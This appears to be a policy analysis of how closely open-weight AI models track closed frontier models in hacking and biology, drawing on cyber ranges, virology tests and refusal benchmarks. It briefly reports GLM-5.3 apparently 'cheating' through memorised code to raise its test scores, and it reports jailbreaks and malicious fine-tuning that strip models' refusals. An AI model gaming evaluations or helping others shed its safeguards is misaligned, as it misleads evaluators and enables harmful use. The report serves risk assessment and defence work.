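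The security company Irregular found much the same when it ran its own copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that the best closed models lead more in sustaining long operations and recovering from setbacks than in basic security knowledge. Kimi K3 did well on single technical tasks. It was also the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which GLM-5.2 had never done. But it completed nothing in the hardest set, which requires finding unknown flaws in real software.

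The longer lag may also arise because a long attack can include one step that is too hard for the weaker model. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for eleven steps of AISI's attack and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from the record of an attempt whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks to test models on.

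### Writing exploits

In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working exploit. The test uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. A model earns credit for each of 16 milestones, which range from making the program crash to running arbitrary code. CAISI also used CTF-Archive, a collection of hard puzzles from a training site for hackers.

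| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |

Based on these results and older tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking, which agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks. CAISI had judged its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, an older model, so by CAISI's measure GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

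The opposite was true of Kimi K3. In general ability it was roughly level with GPT-5.5, but it did noticeably worse at hacking when the British and American institutes tested it together, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) compared it with the best American models, with those models' outer safeguards switched off:

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models, average |
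|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. Three months earlier, no open-weight model had come close. Mythos Preview was the first closed model to complete it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

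The lag therefore depends on how reliable an attacker needs the model to be. Less than four months passed between Mythos Preview's first completed attack and the publication of Kimi K3's weights. But Kimi K3 would have been of little use to an attacker who needed the attack to work most of the time.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was weaker in hacking than in general ability. If Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers, they would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. Safeguards on a closed model would then also slow down its imitators. This explanation is plausible for Kimi K3, but nobody has shown that it is correct. The relative strength of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in hacking suggests that a Chinese developer can get the ability in other ways, and Z.ai's next model is further evidence of this.

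### GLM-5.3

Z.ai published its own test results when it announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's score from two months earlier. On CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, it scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

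Outside evaluators confirmed much of GLM-5.3's improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled from the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattack.

GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The company had seen similar progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

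The near-tie with Mythos 5 on CyberGym is therefore probably misleading. When Epoch AI examined a similar dispute over Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, it found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests used to compare them. Newer, harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

Irregular found another reason to distrust narrow tests. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that the researchers examined, the model made some use of code it remembered from training, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes to support a conclusion it had already reached. Remembering the original program can help a model spot what someone has changed, but it won't help the model find a flaw that was always there. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so this may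 raise the scores of both open and closed models.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones. Barry compared models on the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch AI's combined scale that covers only hacking. He found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and scored about as high as the best closed models had in early 2026.

Anthropic's assessment implies a shorter lag. Fasano and colleagues likened GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which was less than five months older, because both can build complete exploits on their own. The two assessments don't necessarily conflict, because two models can share an ability while one uses it far more reliably, and Epoch AI's scale is meant to measure that difference. Anthropic sells a competing product and has argued that GLM-5.3's release was risky, so I give more weight to Epoch AI's estimate.

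### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

AISI warned in July that its estimate might not last, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured and it could not predict whether open-weight models would follow. Within five months, an open-weight model had followed. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges and finds them about equal. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was about five months. If Mythos Preview, which dates from April, would have done equally well on the new ranges, the lag was closer to seven months.

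The new ranges have better defences than The Last Ones. Doing Life, for example, simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance and runs antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy.

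Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and one could be much better than the other. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, each success would cost about $140 at this success rate, which is still very little for a break-in. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this well even though Moonshot said it had reduced the model's hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026).

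### Why a steady lag still means more capable attackers

AISI concludes that open-weight models' lag behind closed models has stayed roughly the same since July, while open-weight models have become better at hacking. In AISI's first estimate, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, typically stalled a third of the way through an attack on an undefended network. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro could sometimes complete an attack on a defended network.

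*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures this rise by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, the best closed models it covers, this was a little over three hours. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* also estimates that the figure has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. If that pace continues and the lag stays the same, then:

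open-weight task length = closed task length × 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

The study puts the lag of GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, at 5.7 months, which happens to equal the doubling time. If both figures held, open-weight models would handle tasks half as long as those the best closed models can handle. The table starts from 3.2 hours and projects both task lengths forward.

| Months later | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
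|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 5.7 | 6.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 11.4 | 12.8 hours | 6.4 hours |

The lag is 5.7 months in every row, but attackers using the open-weight model can do four times as much in the last row as in the first, so a network that was once safe from open-weight models may no longer be.

A lag of a given number of months also means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 9.8 months. At that slower pace, a lag of 5.7 months would leave open-weight models handling tasks about two-thirds as long as closed models can, instead of half as long. So although AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, open-weight models haven't necessarily come closer to closed ones in ability.

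### Where the tests may be wrong

The Last Ones makes attacks easier than they would be in a real company. Nobody defends the network, a model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a route through the network exists. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in. The December ranges are more realistic, but their antivirus software is a weaker defence than a security team that responds to intruders.

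The tests may also understate the open-weight models' abilities in other ways. AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, but did not test a version with the refusals removed. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 also limited the joint test of that model, and the test's overall estimate of the model's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

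Measured ability also depends on how many tokens the tester allows. In the time-horizon study, giving GPT-5.3-Codex up to 10 million tokens for each task it had failed raised its task length from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. Open-weight models may also gain from a larger token budget, which an attacker can afford if the model is cheap to run.

These errors affect the lag less than they affect any claim about real attacks. A range that is too easy is too easy for both models, so the comparison can still be fair. But because the five-month lag only compares the models, it is little help in judging whether either could break into a well-defended bank. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment is better evidence of real danger, because GLM-5.3 built exploits there for software that millions of people use.

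### How often the open-weight models refused

The models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused narrow tasks, mainly those that involved reverse-engineering a program, but it complied after a few more attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the simulated network. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and AISI did not need to jailbreak it.

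GLM-5.2 was more selective. It refused most of the 30 requests in which CAISI openly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks in CAISI's safeguard tests, which did not state a malicious purpose. It also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

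Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection to GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios, and Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

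Testers ran the closed models in these comparisons with the outer safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full ability. The lag is therefore the time from when a closed developer builds an ability to when anyone can download a model that has it. It doesn't show how much later ordinary customers get the ability from an open-weight model than from a closed one, because the closed model's safeguards may never let them use it.

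### How developers classified the matching closed models

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as reaching its High level for cybersecurity. As with ChatGPT Agent in biology, this was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking when the company released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so neither model has a comparable rating.

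| Open-weight model | Closed model at about the same level | Lag | Evidence | How the closed developer treated the risk from hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI, narrow tasks | No formal threshold |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI, narrow tasks | High, as a precaution |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI, narrow tasks; CAISI | No formal threshold |
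| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months | AISI, 32-step attack | No formal threshold |
| GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry | GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, was High |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months | AISI, three new ranges | Safeguards on Fable 5, the counterpart for general use |

Kimi K3 is missing because the joint test did not match it with a closed model. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored above GLM-5.2 but below the scores CAISI had recorded for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

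GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex only on narrow tasks, which doesn't prove that it would count as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's definition of High includes carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets without human help, and GLM-5.2 could not complete an attack even on an undefended target. Kimi K3.1 Pro came much closer to that definition, completing an attack on a small simulated network with basic defences in three of ten attempts.

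## How close open-weight models have come in biology

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated company network from start to finish, but they can't let people make a dangerous virus to see whether a model helps them, so they measure parts of the problem instead. Some tests consist of questions about laboratory work, and others of tasks that a biologist would do on a computer. In a few trials, beginners practise the techniques safely in a real laboratory. Refusal tests measure only whether a model is willing to answer.

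Question-and-answer tests are the most common evaluations of biological risk because their results are easy to compare across models and over time. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that these tests made up around 40% of Anthropic's published evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

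The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio published in 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, and 57 expert virologists helped develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Some questions include pictures, and many depend on tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. The test covers methods that could be used for both medicine and harm, but leaves out openly hazardous material.

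Each question comes with a list of four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one:

score = questions with every statement judged correctly ÷ all questions

The scoring rule is strict because a question counts as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If a question has seven statements and errors are independent, someone who judges 89% of statements correctly will get the whole question right 44% of the time, while someone who judges 81% correctly will do so 23% of the time.

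The results in 2025 were close to those two figures. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. On the same questions, o3 beat 94% of the experts. Although its score was about twice theirs, its advantage on each statement may have been fairly small.

The test leaves out most of what makes laboratory work hard, including getting the materials, handling them skilfully, noticing when something has gone wrong and keeping a procedure going for weeks. The questions also describe the problem in an expert's words, and a beginner might not be able to describe it that way. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological danger is harder to recognise than danger from hacking. A model can carry out a cyberattack itself, but a person has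 to do the physical work in biology, so there is unlikely to be one clear point at which a model becomes dangerous.

### Test scores and the lag

Closed models have improved slowly on the VCT since o3. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's testing, higher than every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. That is about ten points more than o3 scored 14 months earlier, or a gain of 0.7 points a month. At this pace, a two-point error in a model's score would change its estimated lag by almost three months.

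Some open-weight models have scores in the same range. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model in November, gives VCT scores of 56.4% for GLM-5.2, 52.0% for Beam and 50.5% for Kimi K3. These figures would put GLM-5.2 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models' scores come from different testers, and the VCT has a full version with pictures and a text-only version. Reflection's figures are better for comparing open-weight models with one another than for calculating how far they trail closed ones.

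The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test allows a somewhat better comparison because it contains only text. SecureBio modelled the test on the VCT, but it covers routine laboratory methods rather than virology.

| Model | Weights | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | About 60% | SecureBio |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 59.3% | Reflection AI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 56.2% | SecureBio |
| Beam | Open | 48.5% | Reflection AI |

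All four models did better than the median expert, who scored below 33%. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, about a month after OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to its first outside users and about three months after GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 therefore probably lagged OpenAI's models by between one and three months on this test.

The two tests rank the open-weight models differently. GLM-5.2 beat Kimi K3 by about six points on the VCT but trailed it by at least seven in molecular biology. A model's abilities can therefore vary even within biology.

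Refusals can make the lag look shorter than it is. Suppose a closed model knows the answers to 60% of a test's questions but refuses a random 35% of the questions. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, the model will score 39%, and an open-weight model with much less knowledge could match it. Testers can leave out the refused questions, but the remaining ones may be unusually easy. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over half of the molecular biology test and did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. If Opus 4 would have done as well on the questions it refused, a closed model may have been near Kimi K3's level in May 2025, and the lag would be more than a year.

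SecureBio tries to make scores comparable by running every model on its public dashboard with identical settings. It combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general scale. But on this index too, some newer closed models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more questions. Scores can also change between versions of the same model. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on a test of very specialised biology in SecureBio's April report, while the June report implies a score of about 59%.

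Other evidence suggests a short lag. Independent evaluators found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had similar dual-use abilities to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused less often. Moonshot released the weights in January 2026, about two months after Opus 4.5 and less than two months after GPT-5.2. The Next Web reports that SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. SecureBio sometimes cites a lag of about four months, but that figure is for general ability.

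Most of these estimates are shorter than the lag of four to seven months that AISI found in hacking. Open-weight models may be closer to the frontier in biology, but the difference could also come from the tests. In hacking, open-weight models did better on single tasks than on long attacks, and most biology tests consist of single questions. Longer biology tasks might show a longer lag. SecureBio has some longer tasks, in which a model uses protein-design software or writes code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best model SecureBio had tested on every protein-design task that the model did not refuse.

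### What happens when beginners use the models

Two studies from February 2026 measured how much AI models help people who know little biology. Zhang and Knight's group gave beginners difficult problems to solve on a computer, while Hong and Kleinman's had them work in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Ten of the 57 participants, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, took the question-and-answer tests, including the VCT.

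| Who answered | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Beginners with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% |
| Beginners with AI models | 27.7% |
| o3 alone | 43.8% |

The rows come from different sets of questions, so small differences mean little. But models often did better alone than when beginners used them, which suggests that the participants didn't know how to get the best answers or when to trust them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

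The laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit. Its 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and worked on their own for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 with their safety classifiers off.

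Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times. People with AI also did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

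The participants' conversations suggest some reasons the models didn't help more. The models gave useful instructions for step-by-step procedures but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and beginners had trouble spotting the mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

The models in this trial included o3, which had beaten most virologists on the VCT. A model can therefore outscore experts on that test without enabling most beginners to do the work. An open-weight model with a similar score is no more likely to enable them. The trial is fairly direct evidence about such models because its participants used closed models with the classifiers off.

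This reassurance is limited because the trial used models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have since gone well past that level in general ability. Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never showed the models a picture of their work. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in other ways, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and let people do some steps separately.

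The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training. They can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, and they have some of the practical skill that a chatbot can't teach. SecureBio's biologists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, although the experts still had to supply judgement that the model lacked.

### How often the models refuse

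A model's biological ability matters less if the model refuses dangerous requests. SecureBio's BioTIER test measures refusal with 398 prompts that a model should refuse from ordinary users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 52 models, ten times each. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47% of the dangerous prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96%.

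The table uses the July results where Marshall and colleagues tested a model twice, and adds later results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Beam.

| Model | Weights | Dangerous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 74% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 66% |
| Beam | Open | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 52% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47% |
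| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 6% |

Beam's result suggests an open-weight model can now refuse about as often as some leading closed ones. Reflection ran that test itself and used different models to grade the answers, so the match with GPT-5.6 Sol is only approximate. The closed models' results also reflect filters outside the model, while Beam's come from its training alone.

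Closed developers can also strengthen their safeguards after release. In its first BioTIER test, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of the dangerous prompts. A few weeks later it refused 74%, and by then nearly all of its refusals came from the programming interface rather than the model. But GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67% to 52% over a similar period.

Two other evaluations of GLM-5.2 also found weak safeguards. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. In SaferAI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. This may be because dual-use tasks resemble ordinary research, whereas many BioTIER prompts are more obviously dangerous.

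A high refusal rate can also be misleading. For Weidener and Brkić (2026), in *RefusalBench*, the important question is how well a model separates dangerous requests from legitimate ones. A simple measure is:

separation = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

In *RefusalBench*, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts but also 91% of the harmless ones, a gap of at most nine percentage points. Grok 4.20 also refused nearly all the dangerous prompts but only 3% of the harmless ones. On BioTIER, however, Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts. Refusal rates evidently depend heavily on which prompts the testers choose.

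On BioTIER too, strict safeguards block some harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. Marshall and colleagues found that most of its mistakes were on harmless questions about subjects close to dangerous ones.

DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95% of the dangerous prompts in safeguard tests, but these tests count a confident wrong answer the same as a correct one. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the best closed safeguards "offer little practical security" if highly capable, permissive open-weight models are free. That conclusion holds only if the open-weight models are good enough to help as well as willing to answer.

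### Matched closed models and their safeguards

The closed models that open-weight models appear to match in biology or general ability had stronger biological safeguards:

| Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Evidence for the match | How the closed developer treated biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Independent evaluation of dual-use ability | High |
| Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Independent evaluation of dual-use ability | ASL-3 |
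| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | CAISI, general ability only | High |
| Kimi K3 | GPT-5.5 | Molecular biology test, two testers | High |

The Kimi K2.5 evaluation is the best evidence here because the same evaluators tested all three models for dual-use ability. CAISI did not measure GLM-5.2's ability in biology, so the match for GLM-5.2 assumes that it is about as good at biology as at other tasks.

OpenAI first applied its High rating in biology as a precaution, and Anthropic did the same with its ASL-3 protections. An open-weight model that matches one of the models under these measures has therefore reached a level at which a careful developer was no longer willing to assume that its own model was safe, but the match doesn't show that the open-weight model is dangerous.

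Suppose OpenAI sees a 20% chance (an invented number) that GPT-5.2 can give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon. If Kimi K2.5 is equally capable, the chance is about 20% for it too, and probably either both models can give that help or neither can. If neither can, OpenAI's safeguards prevented little and Moonshot's release did little damage. If both can, anyone has been able to download a model capable of giving that help since January 2026.

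It is reasonable to take precautions against a 20% chance of a catastrophe. The case is at least as strong for the open-weight model, since nobody can add effective safeguards to it later. The laboratory trial is a reason to lower the estimate for beginners using models from mid-2025, but it can't settle the question for newer models or people with training.

Google DeepMind is a partial exception to the move away from inability findings. Marshall and colleagues report that the company placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though Gemini 3 Pro reached an earlier alert threshold and both models have precautionary protections. If the finding for Gemini 3.1 Pro is sound, it would also cover open-weight models that are no more capable in biology. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every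 expert in SecureBio's VCT results, and OpenAI treats GPT-5.5, the next model to do so, as High. The two companies' thresholds differ, and a VCT score doesn't determine whether a model reaches either one.

Anthropic was more definite in its judgement of Claude Opus 4.8 than of Opus 4. According to Marshall and colleagues, Opus 4.8's safeguards reflect evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of its separate threshold for helping experts develop new ones. No test has yet shown an open-weight model matching Opus 4.8 in biology. However, SaferAI put the open-weight lag behind Opus 4.7 at a few months, and Anthropic expects the two Claude models to be similar in this field, which suggests that an open-weight model may match Opus 4.8 soon.

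Open-weight developers have published much less about where their own models stand. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework, according to The Next Web. Reflection did assess Beam and rated its biological risk "Limited", meaning that the model doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. Beam can score more than twice as high as expert virologists on the VCT and still receive this rating because GLM-5.2, which was already freely available, scored higher.

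## What fine-tuning for harm adds to a published model

Most tests of open-weight models measure the version that the developer published. An attacker can download that version and train it further, so its scores may understate the harm people could do with it. Evaluators can check for this with worst-case fine-tuning, in which they train a model to be as useful as possible for a harmful purpose and then test the result.

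OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for harm before publishing it in August 2025, and called this malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments. Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests when nobody had tampered with it.

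### The attacker in OpenAI's study

OpenAI assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect data on the harmful subject and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. The attacker has good software for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This description fits a government or a rich criminal group better than a lone extremist. OpenAI's researchers simulated this attacker using the training methods they use for the company's own reasoning models.

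In "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to remove its refusals and to raise its ability in biology and hacking. To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on graduate-level science questions. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk in OpenAI's framework, because gpt-oss was far below the framework's High threshold for it and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

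The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1. The biology tests used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get from a closed model with jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into parts that look harmless.

### Results in biology

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it worked on biology problems, because earlier work had shown that browsing raises scores on such problems a good deal. The training data came from public and internal collections. OpenAI also had o3 insert mistakes into laboratory protocols to train gpt-oss to find them.

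| Test | What it asks for | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against the open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
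| TroubleshootingBench | Faults in protocols that are not online | Lower | Clearly higher than all |

Some of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing questions. The published gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question, while the tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, despite the extra training. Asking many copies the same question and taking the most common answer didn't help.

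SecureBio ran four more tests, including the questions from its virology test that don't need pictures. On average the tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include.

### Results in hacking

Fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. OpenAI trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions and tested it on a separate set of professional-level puzzles. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five small cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

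Wallace and colleagues suggest why fine-tuning gpt-oss for hacking added little. The published model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much, since the tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from a general weakness at long tasks. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. It had already had a lot of training in such skills, and a few hundred more puzzles did not fix these weaknesses.

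A real attacker could also keep trying. If attempts were independent, a model with a 10% chance of solving a puzzle would solve it within ten attempts 65% of the time. But a model often fails the same way each time, so Wallace and colleagues fitted a formula that allows for this:

chance of success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, and *α* measures how much new attempts add. At *α* = 1, the attempts are independent. At *α* = 0.5, ten attempts count as about three, and the 65% falls to 28%. From the scores they had, the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts each. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws can make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a company's live network probably can't.

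### Below High, and little beyond other open models

OpenAI concluded that the tuned model was below High capability, a claim about absolute risk, and that it added little to what existing open-weight models could do in biology, a claim about marginal risk. Both conclusions contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The argument that the tuned gpt-oss is below High depends on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The tuned model did no better than o3 overall. In hacking, the margin below the threshold is wide, because a model that can't complete an easy cyber range without hints is a long way from attacking a defended company. The margin was smaller in biology, where o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of the four tests OpenAI was using, all except ProtocolQA.

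OpenAI's researchers may also have missed some of the model's ability. They say their training data was fairly small and had gaps, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that the tools they built around the model were simple. An attacker might get more out of the model by training it on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

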